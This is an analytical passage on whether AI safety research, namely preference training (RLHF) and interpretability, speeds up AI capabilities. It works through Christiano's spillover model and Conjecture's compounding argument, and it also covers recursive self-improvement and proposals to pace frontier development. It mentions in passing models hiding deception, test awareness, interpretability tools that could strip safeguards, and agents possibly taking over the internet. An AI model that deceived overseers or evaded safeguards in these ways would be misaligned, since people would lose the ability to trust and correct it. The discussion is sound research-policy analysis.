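Much then depends on which tasks researchers choose. Nanda and colleagues pick theirs for safety and regard commercial uses mainly as a source of feedback. Potts would like interpretability researchers to "book some more concrete wins when it comes to improving models" and to depend less on AI safety as their purpose. That is sensible advice for a field that wants more respect and more recruits, but it would also move people from problems like Sonnet 4.5's awareness that it is being tested to problems like the length of a model's reasoning, which the companies that build the models already have strong reasons to work on.

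## Whether faster AI progress is always a cost

People who object to RLHF or interpretability research for speeding up AI progress assume that it is worse for dangerous AI to arrive sooner. Most people in the dispute, including Paul Christiano, accept this as a general rule. They disagree about how much harm a small speedup does and whether some of the lost time is regained later. Conjecture took the strictest position in 2023. It called faster public progress towards general AI "obviously bad" for anyone who sees a serious chance of catastrophe, and argued that even small speedups do great damage because they compound.

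### Whether a small push grows

Conjecture illustrated the argument with a hypothetical graph of two exponential curves. The curve with a small early gain in capabilities reaches the level of the first "lethal" AI well before the other.

To see whether this follows, suppose that the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. In the exponential case, capabilities $C$ grow in proportion to their current level:

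$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC$$

Now suppose a discovery raises $C$ by 5% overnight. The field continues along the same curve as before, but from a later point on it. Its lead is the time everyone else would have needed to make the same gain. If capabilities double every $T$ months and the gain is a fraction $j$, the lead is

$$L = T \log_2(1 + j)$$

With a doubling time of 12 months, a 5% gain puts progress about 0.8 months ahead, and that lead stays constant. The gap between the curves with and without the gain widens, because it is 5% of a growing number, but dangerous AI still arrives only about 0.8 months early.

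One participant in the discussion of Conjecture's essay made this point and concluded that compounding adds nothing to the estimate. Another thought compounding might still matter if growth were hyperbolic, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last, but the lead stays constant in that case too, because a jump only skips progress the field would have made anyway. Under hyperbolic growth, though, a gain of a given size saves more time early on. If growth is due to become explosive in ten years, a 5% gain brings that date forward by nearly six months, compared with just over one month if explosive growth is two years away. The early gain is correspondingly harder to make, since the whole field would have needed nearly six months to make it.

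Critics also noticed that the "small" gain in Conjecture's graph was about a doubling of capabilities, since the raised curve was at about twice the level of the other when it reached the lethal threshold. One critic compared it to finding a way to get GPT-3's performance with GPT-2's computing power. No estimate of RLHF's effect is nearly that large.

Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant as an illustration, and gave an example about investment. If a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, and this grows by 20% a year, it becomes about $12 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $200 billion and grows at the same rate, it reaches about $1,240 billion. The extra money is still 1% of the total, and the lead is still a little under three weeks.

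### What makes a lead grow or shrink

The lead stays constant only if the pace of progress depends solely on the current level of capabilities. In practice, the pace also depends on money, chips and people.

If a discovery attracts investment that would not otherwise have come, it speeds up the field as well as moving it ahead, and the lead grows for as long as the extra money lasts. This argument supports Conjecture's position better than the graph does. Conjecture used it for chain-of-thought prompting, which it thought had drawn money into the field by making models look more powerful to outsiders. One participant thought the technique had spread too quickly for any delay to matter much, but agreed that any effect must have come through investment.

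Inputs that grow steadily over time have the opposite effect. It takes years to build a chip factory or train a researcher, and much of this happens on a schedule that one discovery barely changes. A jump in capabilities saves the rest of the field a fixed amount of work. If the field's workforce and computing power double every year regardless, then a year later it could do that work in half the time. The 0.8-month lead from a 5% gain would then shrink to 0.4 months after one year and 0.2 after two.

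The worry about growing leads therefore applies more to RLHF than to interpretability. ChatGPT brought in money, so its lead could grow. The work on induction heads mainly saved designers some trial and error, and a lead from that kind of finding probably fades.

### Time regained later

Christiano's defence of RLHF relies partly on the claim that a lead in AI progress shrinks over time. He argued that holding back RLHF would create a capability overhang, a gap between what existing AI could do and what people have so far got out of it. People would underestimate AI for longer, then realise their mistake and rush to catch up. By the same reasoning, he would rather see the first AI able to transform society come from a $10 billion training run than from a $1 billion one, because low spending leaves room for a sudden increase.

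In the discussion under Conjecture's essay, he gave an example in which making AI look one year more advanced now brings the end point only half a year closer. The rest of progress depends on slower processes, such as building chips, training people and developing products. These speed up when AI looks impressive, but they still take time.

For example, suppose that without the push, AI would reach a certain useful level in 2026 and become dangerous in 2030. With the push, it reaches the useful level in 2025 and becomes dangerous in mid-2029. Safety researchers lose a year before the useful level but gain half a year between the two levels. If a year after the useful level is worth twice as much to them as a year before it, the loss and the gain cancel out.

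More generally, if a one-year push brings the end point forward by $r$ years, the effects cancel when a later year is worth

$$\frac{1}{1 - r}$$

earlier ones. With $r$ at 0.5, this is 2. With $r$ at 0.9, it is 10, and if the whole year carries through to the end point, no value of later time can make up for the loss.

Christiano guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe, although he thought the average difference was smaller. Researchers can learn more from models that show the dangerous behaviour, and funders and governments do more once a risk looks immediate. He thought this made acceleration in 2023 much less harmful than it appeared, but he didn't claim it was good.

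### Objections to the overhang argument

The overhang might never have closed otherwise. One participant asked readers to imagine a world in which an overhang was the only thing keeping people from general AI. Closing it in that world would bring the danger forward. The same participant thought that closing an overhang was clearly good only if it was almost certain to close anyway and closing it early had no further effect on capabilities. The second condition requires that nobody invest more because of what they saw or learn anything new from using the better models.

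The participant's ideal case was a button that instantly delivers half of the remaining research and then stops research for half of the remaining time. Dangerous AI would still arrive on the original date, but safety researchers would have much stronger models to work with during the pause. ChatGPT was different because investors saw it and spent more. Christiano's figure of half a year accounts for some of this extra spending, but it is a guess, and a strong enough investment response would leave little time to regain.

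Some preliminary evidence also counts against his view. A member of AI Impacts, a group that studies how technologies progress, reported that in its data on AI and other fields, large advances did not seem to change the proportional rate of later progress. If the lost time were regained later, progress should have slowed after these advances. However, the data were limited, the group had done no rigorous statistics, and the work was unpublished.

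Conjecture objected that there is no clear line between closing an overhang and discovering a new capability, and that nobody knows which capabilities are safe in which models. It compared each advance to rolling a die that becomes more heavily loaded towards catastrophe each time. It wrote that GPT-5 might be safe by itself but dangerous once people had added other techniques to it. This is a serious objection to extracting everything a model can do as quickly as possible. But it is also a reason to discover dangerous combinations in weaker models, since the same techniques would do more damage if people first applied them to stronger ones.

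Conjecture also wanted a much higher standard of proof for any argument in favour of acceleration, because such arguments can bring money and prestige, and a single group can act on one without anyone else's agreement. A participant who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that alignment researchers faced quite different pressures, since they felt uncomfortable about contributing to a disaster and their friends and colleagues approved of safety work. Each description is probably accurate for some people. Conjecture's warning applies best to companies that sell the models they study.

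### When acceleration stopped being good

Christiano thought that speeding up AI had probably changed from good to bad around the time of GPT-3. He guessed that if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010 instead of 2020, AI would have reached its early 2023 level in about 2018, and would then have been improving more slowly because developers had already used up the easy gains. The lead would have shrunk from ten years to five, and people would have had about eight years to study models between GPT-3 and the early 2023 level, instead of fewer than three.

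Conjecture put the turning point at GPT-2 or a similar event because it thought that GPT-2 and GPT-3 had committed the field to large, general language models, which it considered one of the worse approaches for safety. Developers might otherwise have combined smaller networks that each solved part of a problem. If so, early progress affected what kind of AI people built as well as when dangerous AI would arrive. RLHF may have contributed to the field's commitment by making large language models easier to sell. Christiano's argument assumes that the field would have followed roughly the same path anyway.

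The turning point matters for judging RLHF because the research took time to have its effects. Christiano defended his work partly by saying that people in 2018 did very little each week to reduce AI risk, so losing a week did little harm. But his team's work affected commercial AI mainly from late 2022, after his own turning point, so the weeks lost were in 2022 and 2023. By then he thought faster progress was probably harmful, though less harmful than most critics believed. He also thought it fairly likely that he would later conclude that progress in 2023 had been good, if the best safety work turned out to need stronger models.

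### AI's growing part in AI research

The case for regained time depends on slow outside inputs setting the pace of progress, so it weakens if AI systems do more of the research themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) claims that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, examined how strong the feedback is when better algorithms make models more capable and more capable models help researchers find better algorithms. If the supply of human researchers, chips and other outside inputs stopped growing, progress could fizzle out, continue at an exponential rate or accelerate on its own. It would accelerate if the product of three numbers is greater than 1. The first is the return to research,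 which they put at about 1 because algorithms have improved about as fast as research effort has grown. The second is the increase in research effort from a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. The third is how strongly that index responds to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5.

The second number would therefore have to be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Even if they were right, a fourfold gain over 16 points would be only 9% per point.

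This puts the feedback at somewhat more than half the strength needed for AI progress to accelerate on its own. In the same model, with outside inputs growing steadily, feedback of this strength would still eventually make progress a little more than twice as fast as without AI's help. Amodei could therefore be right that AI is speeding up AI progress, even though the process can't yet sustain itself.

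The calculation is rough. Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the second number, and they thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. But the feedback seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. However, better algorithms may need ever larger training runs to be useful, in which case the supply of chips would still set the pace.

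How long a safety researcher's accidental contribution to AI capabilities lasts depends on where the research inputs come from. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that research effort had been tripling every year. If none of that growth depended on AI's own capabilities, a one-month lead would shrink to about ten days after a year. But if AI does more of the research, or if its revenue pays for the extra chips, growth depends increasingly on AI's capabilities, so leads last longer and less of the lost time is recovered.

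### What a month is worth now

A one-time jump in capabilities moves the field past progress it was about to make. Unless that lead later shrinks, safety researchers lose time with models at roughly the current level. The value of that time depends on what they can learn from those models.

Amodei thinks the answer has changed completely since 2023, when an open letter called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Elon Musk signed the letter and that Amodei and Sam Altman did not. Amodei still thinks the pause made little sense then, because the models could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. In 2026, he believes that "an extra year or two" before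 models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk if developers use the time for alignment. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported his call to slow down.

The comparison with bacteria goes too far. Amodei was Christiano's manager at OpenAI when the RLHF work began, and that work used models much weaker than those of 2023 to produce a method companies still use. But a month of safety research is very probably worth more now than in 2018. Researchers can study deception and unauthorised actions in models that companies use, and AI agents can test possible fixes at low cost. Christiano also expected the harm from a lost month to grow as more of the world prepared for AI.

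A month lost now is also harder to make up than one lost in 2018, when safety researchers had many better years ahead. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months of his September essay. If he is even roughly right, the more valuable time that Christiano hoped to lengthen has largely begun, and faster progress would shorten it.

A month is 4% to 8% of the one or two years that Amodei considers so valuable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that a year or two would be enough. He thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of slower progress. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an immediate pause in AI research and development and an attempt to negotiate an international agreement.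 On his view a single month does less to solve the problem, but it is still worth preserving.

Companies have so far offered much less than a year of delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still rejects a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Besides delaying its next pretraining run, Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls this hopelessly inadequate and assumes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extreme capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, about as long as the higher estimates of ChatGPT's effect on the arrival of general AI.

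Amodei also wants a law requiring a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Over six generations, that adds up to 12 to 18 months, which is within his "year or two". The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

Other developers and governments would also have to cooperate with a slowdown. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown Amodei proposed in September and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Trump and China's leader have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but neither government has agreed to slow development.

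## How spillover should enter the choice between the two kinds of research

The harm from losing a month to faster AI progress can be real but too small to decide which research to fund. In a comment on Conjecture's essay, Christiano wrote that the argument needed numbers to be useful, and he offered a simple model.

### Christiano's model

The model has three inputs:

- $A$ is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) divided by the number of all AI researchers. Christiano guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
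- $B$ is the spillover rate, or how much a safety researcher who ignores spillover speeds up capabilities, as a fraction of what the same person would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- $C$ is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI and 1,000 of them work on safety, so that $A$ is 10%. In a month, the safety researchers make a month of safety progress. If they all worked on capabilities instead, they would speed up capabilities by about a tenth of a month. At a spillover rate of 10%, they speed capabilities up by a hundredth of a month, or about seven hours, without meaning to. With $C$ at 10, that does as much harm as losing a tenth of a month of safety progress. In general,

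$$\frac{\text{harm from spillover}}{\text{benefit to safety}} = A \times B \times C$$

The harm is therefore 10% of the benefit if $A$ is 10%, and 1% if $A$ is 1%.

$C$ is greater than 1 because faster safety research helps only safety research, whereas faster capabilities progress leaves less time for everything that prepares society for AI, including new laws and better computer security. If there are ten such activities and they matter equally, $C$ is 10. Christiano wasn't sure whether there were two others, ten or a hundred. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that safety research loses people and AI systems as well as time when competition is fierce. Only spillover that makes competition worse, as ChatGPT's success did, causes this extra harm, so a single value of $C$ for all research doesn't capture it.

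Christiano thought that others in AI safety assumed a much higher spillover rate than he did. They seemed to put $B$ at about 1, or about 10 for work they considered good alignment research. The table keeps $C$ at 10 and gives the harm as a share of the benefit.

| Spillover rate | $A$ = 1% | $A$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,000% |

A rate of 10 means that safety researchers speed up capabilities ten times as much by accident as they would on purpose. Some people have a reason for believing something like this, though it sounds absurd. In another discussion, one participant, whose main example was Christiano's early work on human feedback, argued that people worried about AI safety are unusually good at picturing general AI and at looking for designs more interesting than a bigger network. Christiano replied that most such ideas had made no difference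 to progress. He granted that spillover would be worth thinking about if $B$ were 1, and a major consideration in choosing projects if it were 10.

Christiano also thought his own estimate was too high, because with $C$ at 10 safety research is only a tenth of what makes AI safer, while the model treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. He put capabilities research's share below 30%, with the rest coming from sources such as more computing power, experience with products and the training of new people. This correction lowers the range from 1–10% to 0.3–3%, and his personal estimate was about 1%.

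### How well anyone knows the inputs

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 full-time people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. That is 1% of a field of 60,000 and 10% of a field of 6,000, so $A$ depends largely on whether the field includes everyone who does AI research or only those who advance the strongest models.

Counts of papers give a similar range. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted by three leading machine learning conferences since 2019, based on its title and abstract. The share about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covers a much larger body of academic literature through 2023, found that safety research was growing fast but still a tiny part of AI research. Paper counts are also an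 imperfect measure, because much of the work that advances the strongest models never appears at a conference.

AI systems that do research will make head counts less meaningful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation may speed up safety research less than capabilities research, because progress in safety is harder to measure, and that human institutions may not speed up at all. If AI agents tripled the output of safety researchers and multiplied that of capabilities researchers by ten, an $A$ of 10% would be equivalent to one of about 3%. The harm from spillover would then be a smaller share of the benefit, even though safety was falling behind. A low result from Christiano's formula therefore means only that safety researchers are a small part of the problem, not that things are going well. Slow institutions would also raise $C$, because each month would matter more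 to them.

$B$ is the hardest input to estimate, and the history of RLHF isn't enough to determine it. The earlier estimates of how much sooner RLHF brought dangerous AI ranged from less than a day to about seven weeks. Suppose that 20 people worked on RLHF for four years while 10,000 people worked on AI. If those 20 had worked directly on capabilities instead, they would have advanced the field by about three days, ignoring that researchers get in each other's way. A one-day effect then implies a spillover rate of about 0.3, and a seven-week effect implies about 17.

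Christiano's guess about his own work raises the same difficulty. He thought he had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent, which is as much as 30 average researchers would add in a field of 10,000. Part of that work was on language models themselves, and he might have contributed as much as many average researchers if he had worked only on capabilities. His guess is therefore compatible with an average spillover rate of 10%, but it suggests that a few projects account for most of the spillover.

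The relevant figure for a funder is how much spillover one more researcher would cause. RLHF has already been invented, and companies now routinely train their models on preferences, so another person in that field would probably cause much less spillover than the pioneers did.

### Comparing two agendas

Christiano treated safety research as a single activity. The extension below, which compares two agendas, is this reference's own and not his.

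Let $v$ be the safety value of one more researcher in an agenda, relative to the average safety researcher, who has a value of 1. On the same scale, that researcher's spillover costs $A \times C \times B$, so the net value is

$$v - A \times C \times B$$

Preference training is then the better choice for the next researcher if

$$v_{\text{training}} - v_{\text{interp}} > A \times C \times (B_{\text{training}} - B_{\text{interp}})$$

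If the spillover rate is 0.3 for preference training and 0.05 for interpretability, and $C$ is 10, the right-hand side is 0.25 when $A$ is 10% and 0.025 when $A$ is 1%. These rates are illustrative, not measured, but they match the evidence that preference training has so far brought in more money and interpretability has had little visible effect on the strongest models.

If a preference training researcher is worth 1.2 and an interpretability researcher 1.0, the gap of 0.2 falls between these thresholds. A funder who believes that safety researchers are 10% of the field should choose interpretability, and one who believes they are 1% should choose preference training.

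| What changes | $B$ for preference training | $B$ for interpretability | $C$ | Threshold at $A$ = 1% | Threshold at $A$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| A lost month matters less | 0.3 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.008 | 0.075 |
| A lost month matters more | 0.3 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| Preference training spills over as much as capabilities work | 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.95 |
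| Preference training spills over ten times as much | 10 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.995 | 9.95 |
| The two rates swap places | 0.05 | 0.3 | 10 | −0.025 | −0.25 |

The row with $C$ at 3 suits someone who expects progress to slow after an early jump, as Christiano does, or who applies his correction for other drivers of AI progress. In the last row, preference training could be worth 0.25 less than interpretability and still be an equally good choice. That case is plausible because companies may already know nearly everything that one more preference training researcher could tell them, while probes might prove to be a reward that stays reliable through long training runs.

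A small chance of a large discovery can have the same effect. Suppose that one interpretability researcher in 100 finds something that speeds up capabilities 50 times as much as the same person could have done by trying, and that the other 99 have a spillover rate of 0.05. The average rate is then

$$0.99 \times 0.05 + 0.01 \times 50 \approx 0.55$$

Interpretability now has the higher rate, and the threshold at $A$ = 10% falls from 0.25 to −0.25.

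But a discovery that large would probably help safety too. If its safety value is $V$ and it speeds up capabilities by $S$, it does more good than harm when $V$ is greater than $A \times C \times S$. With $A$ at 10% and $C$ at 10, a discovery with an $S$ of 50 must be worth 50 average safety researchers to break even. With $A$ at 1%, it must be worth five. Soares expects interpretability to improve capabilities before it is good enough for safety, which is a reason to doubt that the safety value would arrive in time.

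### The value of the safety work itself

Most of the thresholds in the table are smaller than the uncertainty about $v$. People who disagree about whether interpretability will ever make AI safe differ by far more than 0.25 on the value of an interpretability researcher. Christiano similarly wrote that people who call safety research harmful usually just think it doesn't deliver safety. If they are right, their main complaint should be that the work is a poor use of money, which would be true even if it had no effect on capabilities.

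Barez and colleagues ask whether other methods could do safety tasks, such as detecting deception or finding dangerous capabilities, as well as interpretability can. They note that researchers often judge an interpretability method by whether its explanations seem plausible, without testing them rigorously. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), another survey, warns that people could use interpretability tools to make models better at deception or to remove their safeguards, and that the resources needed to understand a model may grow faster than its capabilities.

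Preference training can have a low or even negative $v$ for a different reason. Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which better alignment makes a system safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. A developer bears only part of the damage from an accident and keeps much of the profit, so it may release the system too early. The harm comes from the premature release and would occur even if the pace of AI progress did not change.

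Each agenda is also more valuable when people are working on the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* suggests that interpretability can be used to diagnose failures of RLHF, find improvements and check whether the training achieved what its developers intended. A team that can find hidden deception needs some way to train it out, and after that training it needs to know whether the model has only learned to hide the deception.

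As more people join preference training, each additional person adds less, and interpretability becomes more valuable because there is more training to check. A funder applying the formula should therefore keep moving people into preference training until the difference between the two values shrinks to the threshold, rather than putting everybody into one agenda. At $A$ = 1%, the spillover changes that stopping point very little.

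It also matters where the researchers come from. One participant in the forum discussions argued that it helps to get capabilities researchers to produce some safety results, even if they don't stop their other work. By Christiano's numbers, persuading them to switch completely is better still. A person who leaves capabilities for preference training reduces the field's direct capabilities work by 1 and adds back 0.3 through spillover. With $A$ at 10% and $C$ at 10, this adds 0.7 to the value of that person's safety work, compared with 0.95 for somebody who leaves for interpretability. The gap between the agendas is still 0.25, but both now slow AI progress. Since many engineers would rather train models than explain them, preference training may also be easier to recruit them into.

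### Rules for choosing projects

A funder who can't estimate $A$, $B$ and $C$ may prefer a simpler rule. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to improve safety relative to capabilities, and Guest and colleagues advise governments and charities to favour work with the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness. Christiano's rule is to subtract the harm from the benefit and pick the work with the largest remainder. Some critics come close to ruling out any work that advances capabilities.

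The rules can lead to different choices. The net values in this example assume that $A$ is 10% and $C$ is 10.

| Project | Safety value | Spillover rate | Value divided by rate | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | 1.5 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Interpretability | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.75 |
| A new test for power-seeking | 0.2 | 0 | No limit | 0.2 |

A funder who wants the highest net value picks preference training. If only the top two projects are available, a funder who goes by the ratio of safety benefit to spillover picks interpretability, and a funder who bans spillover funds nothing. If the test for power-seeking is also available, the funder who goes by the ratio has to prefer it to both, although it does the least for safety, because it has no spillover and any benefit divided by zero is unlimited.

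Christiano objected to the ratio because, if each unit takes about the same labour, he would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities than one unit of safety and none of capabilities. Another commenter objected that a better ratio is not enough for survival, since safety also has to reach a certain level before dangerous AI arrives.

The ratio makes more sense when the main limit is how much acceleration people will accept. Suppose funders agree to speed up capabilities by no more than three full-time capabilities researchers would. They could support 10 people in preference training, with a total safety value of 15, or 60 in interpretability, with a total of 48. If they can find only 10 researchers, preference training gives 15 and interpretability gives 8. The second situation is probably more common, because AI safety has so few experienced people.

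The net value is more sensitive to guesses. In the example, interpretability is the better choice when $A \times C$ is above 2.8, which means a $C$ above 28 if safety researchers are 10% of the field. Such a value is compatible with Christiano's description of $C$, which allows for anywhere from 2 to 100 other useful activities.

One participant in a debate with Christiano accepted that the underlying goal is to improve safety relative to capabilities, but argued that researchers should in practice try to affect general capabilities as little as possible. The participant reasoned that researchers are uncertain, companies reward them for stronger models, and they easily persuade themselves that their own work is worthwhile. A simple standard that others can measure would be harder to interpret in one's own favor, especially as the field grows. Christiano replied that he was not much of an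 ends-justify-the-means person, but that most of the good arguments for strict moral rules didn't apply here.

A ban could also be too broad. The same participant thought that research on honesty had no effect on general capabilities. Christiano disagreed because he thought that false statements and general unreliability were major obstacles to selling AI systems. A ban on any work that makes AI more valuable would rule out most attempts to fix problems that models have today. Taken to its limit, it would forbid public warnings about AI, since they also attract interest in the technology.

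Christiano was more willing to apply a strict standard to people who build larger models in order to study their dangers sooner. Advancing capabilities is the purpose of that work, so the advance is much larger, and the researchers could usually wait and do the same study once other people had built such models. Someone who avoids every topic with a side effect on capabilities never gets to work on those topics.

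### What companies would pay for anyway

The example also assumes that nobody else would do the work. Companies already pay for usefulness, and Guest and colleagues give several reasons why companies neglect large risks. A company that spends heavily on safety may fall behind its rivals. Users complain quickly about bad answers, so usefulness is easier to measure than the risk of an unlikely disaster. Much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on the public rather than the company.

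To account for this in the model, let $r$ be the chance that a company would have paid for the same work. The public funder then adds only a fraction $1 - r$ of both the benefit and the spillover. If $r$ is 0.6 for preference training and 0.2 for interpretability, the net value of preference training in the example falls from 1.2 to 0.48, and that of interpretability from 0.75 to 0.6. The funder should now choose interpretability instead of preference training.

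The company would also have a researcher to spare. If it moves that person to capabilities, the public funder has indirectly paid for capabilities research. With $A$ at 10% and $C$ at 10, this subtracts another 0.6 for preference training and 0.2 for interpretability, leaving −0.12 and 0.4. So public money for preference training could do net harm even if the work itself were good for safety. With $A$ at 1%, the results are about 0.53 and 0.62, so interpretability still scores higher, but neither does net harm.

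These results depend on the invented values of $r$, and the real gap between the agendas may be smaller because interpretability is also popular. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found more papers on it than on any other part of safety research, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind both employ interpretability teams. In the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano said he thought companies would have adopted RLHF unless cruder methods had worked just as well. That supports a high $r$ for ordinary preference training now, whatever it was in 2017.

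$r$ also varies widely within preference training. One forum participant suggested leaving RLHF to the people who need it for products, so that safety researchers could work on the problems it won't solve, such as models that learn to do whatever earns approval. Another replied that some unusual work on RLHF was still worth doing, such as Redwood Research's attempt to make a reward model's errors extremely rare. A company selling a chatbot would accept a much higher error rate, so it had little reason to do this work itself.

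Guest and colleagues don't conclude that funders should refuse to support work that makes AI more useful. A funder that spends more will eventually run out of projects with a very high ratio and should then fund the next best ones. Experts also disagree about which projects have the best ratios, and some of the paper's own reviewers disagreed with its examples. Guest and colleagues recommend that funders consult outside experts, ask applicants to explain in detail how a project reduces risk, and invite others to criticize the explanation.

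### The cost of giving up topics

Avoiding spillover also slows safety progress. Christiano guessed that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as reducing all safety work by 30%, because each additional person adds less to the topics that remain.

Suppose ten equally valuable topics have ten people each, and 10% more people on a topic produce about 3% more progress, as Christiano guessed for capabilities. If 30% of the people leave every topic, total output falls by about 10%. If the field instead abandons three topics and spreads all 100 people over the other seven, output falls by about 22%. The second loss is slightly more than twice the first, a ratio at the low end of Christiano's range. If one of the abandoned topics is essential to the others, the loss is much greater.

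This argument is strong against a ban and weaker against shifting some researchers from one agenda to another. Moving a tenth of preference training researchers to interpretability would lose little under these assumptions, because the people who leave were adding less than the average. But abandoning preference training would also reduce the value of interpretability, which would have fewer trained behaviours to check and nobody to act on its findings.

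Researchers can sometimes reduce spillover without changing the topic, for example by sharing interpretability findings privately. For preference training, Christiano pointed to Anthropic, which trained an assistant much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT came out and used it for research without drawing attention to it, though it knew that demonstrations would help it raise money. Christiano thought critics should object to companies deliberately creating excitement for their own benefit, rather than to the research that makes products workable. His view fits the evidence that most of ChatGPT's effect came from its public release. But keeping assistants private relies on companies holding back products that could earn them a great deal, and Anthropic released its own assistant after ChatGPT.

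### Many small harms

Christiano's formula already adds up the contributions of all safety researchers, so Conjecture's warning that small accelerations add up is not an objection to it. With a spillover rate of 0.1, 600 safety researchers speed up AI as much as 60 capabilities researchers would. With a rate of 0.3 they speed it up as much as 180 would, and with a rate of 10, as much as 6,000. The small benefits add up too. If each additional contribution counts as much as the last, the ratio of harm to benefit is therefore the same for one researcher as for the whole field.

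But some harms don't grow smoothly. Many small improvements might together make a product good enough to start a race between companies, as ChatGPT did, even if no single one would have been enough. In such cases it makes more sense to consider the effect of a whole research agenda than that of one paper, and this counts against preference training more than against interpretability.

### Work that takes a fixed number of years

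In *A note about differential technological development*, Soares responds to people who say that their research advances alignment more than it advances capabilities. He argues that safety progress can't make up for faster capabilities at any fixed rate, because some safety work has to happen in sequence and more researchers can't finish it sooner.

He illustrates this with a simplified case in which making general AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take one person 25 years. If general AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If a research project does all the parallel work but brings general AI forward by two years, the four slow pieces will be unfinished when general AI arrives, and the project will have done fatal harm.

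The $C$ in Christiano's model then varies with the time left, and is enormous when that time is close to the minimum the slow work needs. In Soares's example, losing two years would do no harm if general AI were 40 years away. If it were five years away, the 25-year projects would fail with or without the loss, and only a long halt to AI development or a different approach to safety could help. This last case applies if the short timelines that Amodei described in September 2026 are right.

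Soares argues from history that a large part of the work must be done in sequence. Einstein needed years of concentrated work to develop general relativity, and fields often advance only when a new generation, trained on slightly wrong concepts, replaces them with better ones. Soares thinks theoretical work on how minds pursue goals has to be done in order, while work close to observing how present models behave is easier to divide among many people. On that view, most preference training belongs to the easily divided part, which was never scarce, so its safety value is low.

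It is less clear whether interpretability can be done in parallel. Soares imagines a large army of people studying the first artificial mind, which is parallel work. A commenter argued that some of it has to be done in sequence, since researchers first had to work out how to interpret transformers at all. If so, interpretability is more valuable than preference training on Soares's assumptions, but the basic insights that make it more valuable are also the most likely to help people design stronger models.

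Christiano disagreed with Soares about how much safety work has to be done in sequence, and said Soares had given no real evidence for his view. Another commenter noted that all the examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineering speeds up greatly when many people work on it, as it does in wartime. A defender of Soares replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what solving it would involve. Capabilities research may also have a slow part. If spillover only helps with capabilities work that many people could do in parallel anyway, and some slower process determines when general AI arrives, the spillover may hardly change the arrival date.

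Soares is surely right that some ideas take years to mature. His example shows that a single exchange rate between safety and capabilities can be badly wrong near a deadline, but it doesn't show how near the deadline is or how much of the work takes years. He still favours some unusual theoretical research that might advance capabilities, as long as the researchers avoid publishing large advances. He expects such work to have a low chance of speeding up AI a lot and mainstream work to have a higher chance of speeding it up a little, and he urges caution about publishing both.

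### The two agendas compared by route

The model combines several routes of spillover into one rate for each agenda. The table lists the routes separately, with a judgement on each based on the effects seen so far and on what other people would probably have done anyway.

| Route | Preference training | Interpretability | Larger for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Considerable. ChatGPT drew perhaps $10 billion or more, and RLHF probably deserves a quarter to a half of the credit. | Small. Buyers who need explanations are still few, because researchers can explain only parts of a model. | Preference training |
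| AI that helps with AI research | Models that follow instructions save researchers time. | Little direct effect so far. | Preference training |
| Ideas for new model designs | Few. | Some, as with H3 and Hyena, though none clearly brought the strongest models sooner. | Interpretability |
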